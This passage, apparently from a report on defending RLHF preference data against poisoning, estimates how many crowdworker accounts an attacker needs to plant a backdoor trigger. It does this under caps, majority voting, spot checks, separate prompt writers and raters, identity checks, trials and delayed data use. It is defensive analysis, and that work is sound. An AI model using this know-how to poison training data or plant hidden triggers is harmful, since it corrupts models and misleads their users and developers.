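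The units are not interchangeable, since a vote takes seconds and a WebGPT comparison took about ten minutes. At that rate, 100 comparisons would take about 17 hours. Only the autocomplete and malware attacks changed a live service. In most of the other cases, one account could submit all the poisoned data if the provider set no limit.

### What makes an attack need more accounts

A cap on each account is simple, but it can remove a lot of honest work. Suppose 20 prolific workers supplied 80% of the 42,500 comparisons, or 34,000, and everyone else supplied fewer than 200 each. A cap of 200 would keep only 4,000 of the prolific workers' comparisons, leaving 12,500 in total. If the attack requires 5% of the data, the attacker would then need 625 false comparisons instead of 2,125, so four accounts would be enough instead of eleven.

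To replace the 30,000 lost comparisons, the provider would have to recruit 150 more people who each reached the cap. The prolific workers would lose most of their income from the project. A larger team would also be harder to train. Ouyang and colleagues explain that OpenAI kept its team small so that staff could communicate closely with full-time contractors.

If three people rate each pair, an attacker needs two false labels to control the result. Controlling 5% of the pairs takes 4,250 labels, or 22 accounts, if the accounts can choose their tasks. If the provider assigns tasks at random, the attacker must supply about 13.5% of all labels to control as many pairs, which takes 87 accounts. These figures assume that honest raters never make mistakes.

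If three raters vote on each pair, the provider must pay for three times as many labels or accept a third as many pairs. Majority voting also discards honest minority opinions, and InstructGPT's contractors agreed only about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues say that most comparisons had one rater because of the cost, and that a provider might sometimes want to give more weight to a minority group's judgement.

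A cheaper method is to give only some tasks to several people. According to OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), the company generally had ten contractors label the same 5% of tasks to check their agreement. This adds 45% to the number of labels, whereas having three people label every task adds 200%. It can expose someone who often chooses the wrong answer, but may miss someone who lies only on prompts containing a trigger.

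Having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would be a stronger defence against backdoors. If the provider assigns the ratings at random, honest people will judge most of the attacker's prompts and teach the reward model to prefer the safe answer even when the trigger is present. The attacker must control more than half the raters if honest raters always choose the safe answer, and about a third if honest raters choose the harmful answer a quarter of the time. In a project with 213 raters who each judge 200 pairs, a third would be 71 accounts, compared with eleven when the attacker's accounts write and rate their own prompts.

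Honest raters would have more work, because each would have to read a stranger's conversation and guess what that person wanted. Their judgements might also be less accurate, because a rater can misread the intention behind a prompt, as Ouyang and colleagues note. The defence fails if raters can choose their tasks, because the attacker could use their accounts to look for prompts with the trigger.

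Identity checks make each account harder to obtain and help the provider remove duplicates. If they let the provider remove three quarters of an attacker's accounts before training, the attacker needs 43 accounts instead of 11 to poison 5% of the data. But they also exclude honest people who lack the right documents or do not want to share them. Restrictions by country can also exclude honest people. Anthropic chose experienced workers based in the United States after finding that Mechanical Turk's general and international workers produced lower-quality work, though Bai and colleagues say they relied on spot checks and did not study this systematically.

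A paid trial can be fairer to honest workers because they earn money during it, but the provider has to pay for both the work and the checking. WebGPT's contractors completed a trial that lasted a few hours, and staff checked their work by hand. If each trial took three hours, an attacker with eleven accounts would have to do 33 hours of convincing work before the attack could begin.

Delaying the use of new contributions gives the provider time to find suspicious accounts and delete their data. It also makes attackers wait longer to learn whether an attack has worked. But honest feedback becomes less useful as the model changes. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly every week for about five weeks and found that the fresh comparisons greatly improved both the data and the models. A 30-day delay would have lasted most of that period. A provider could delay only the data from new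 accounts, but attackers would then have a reason to buy older ones.
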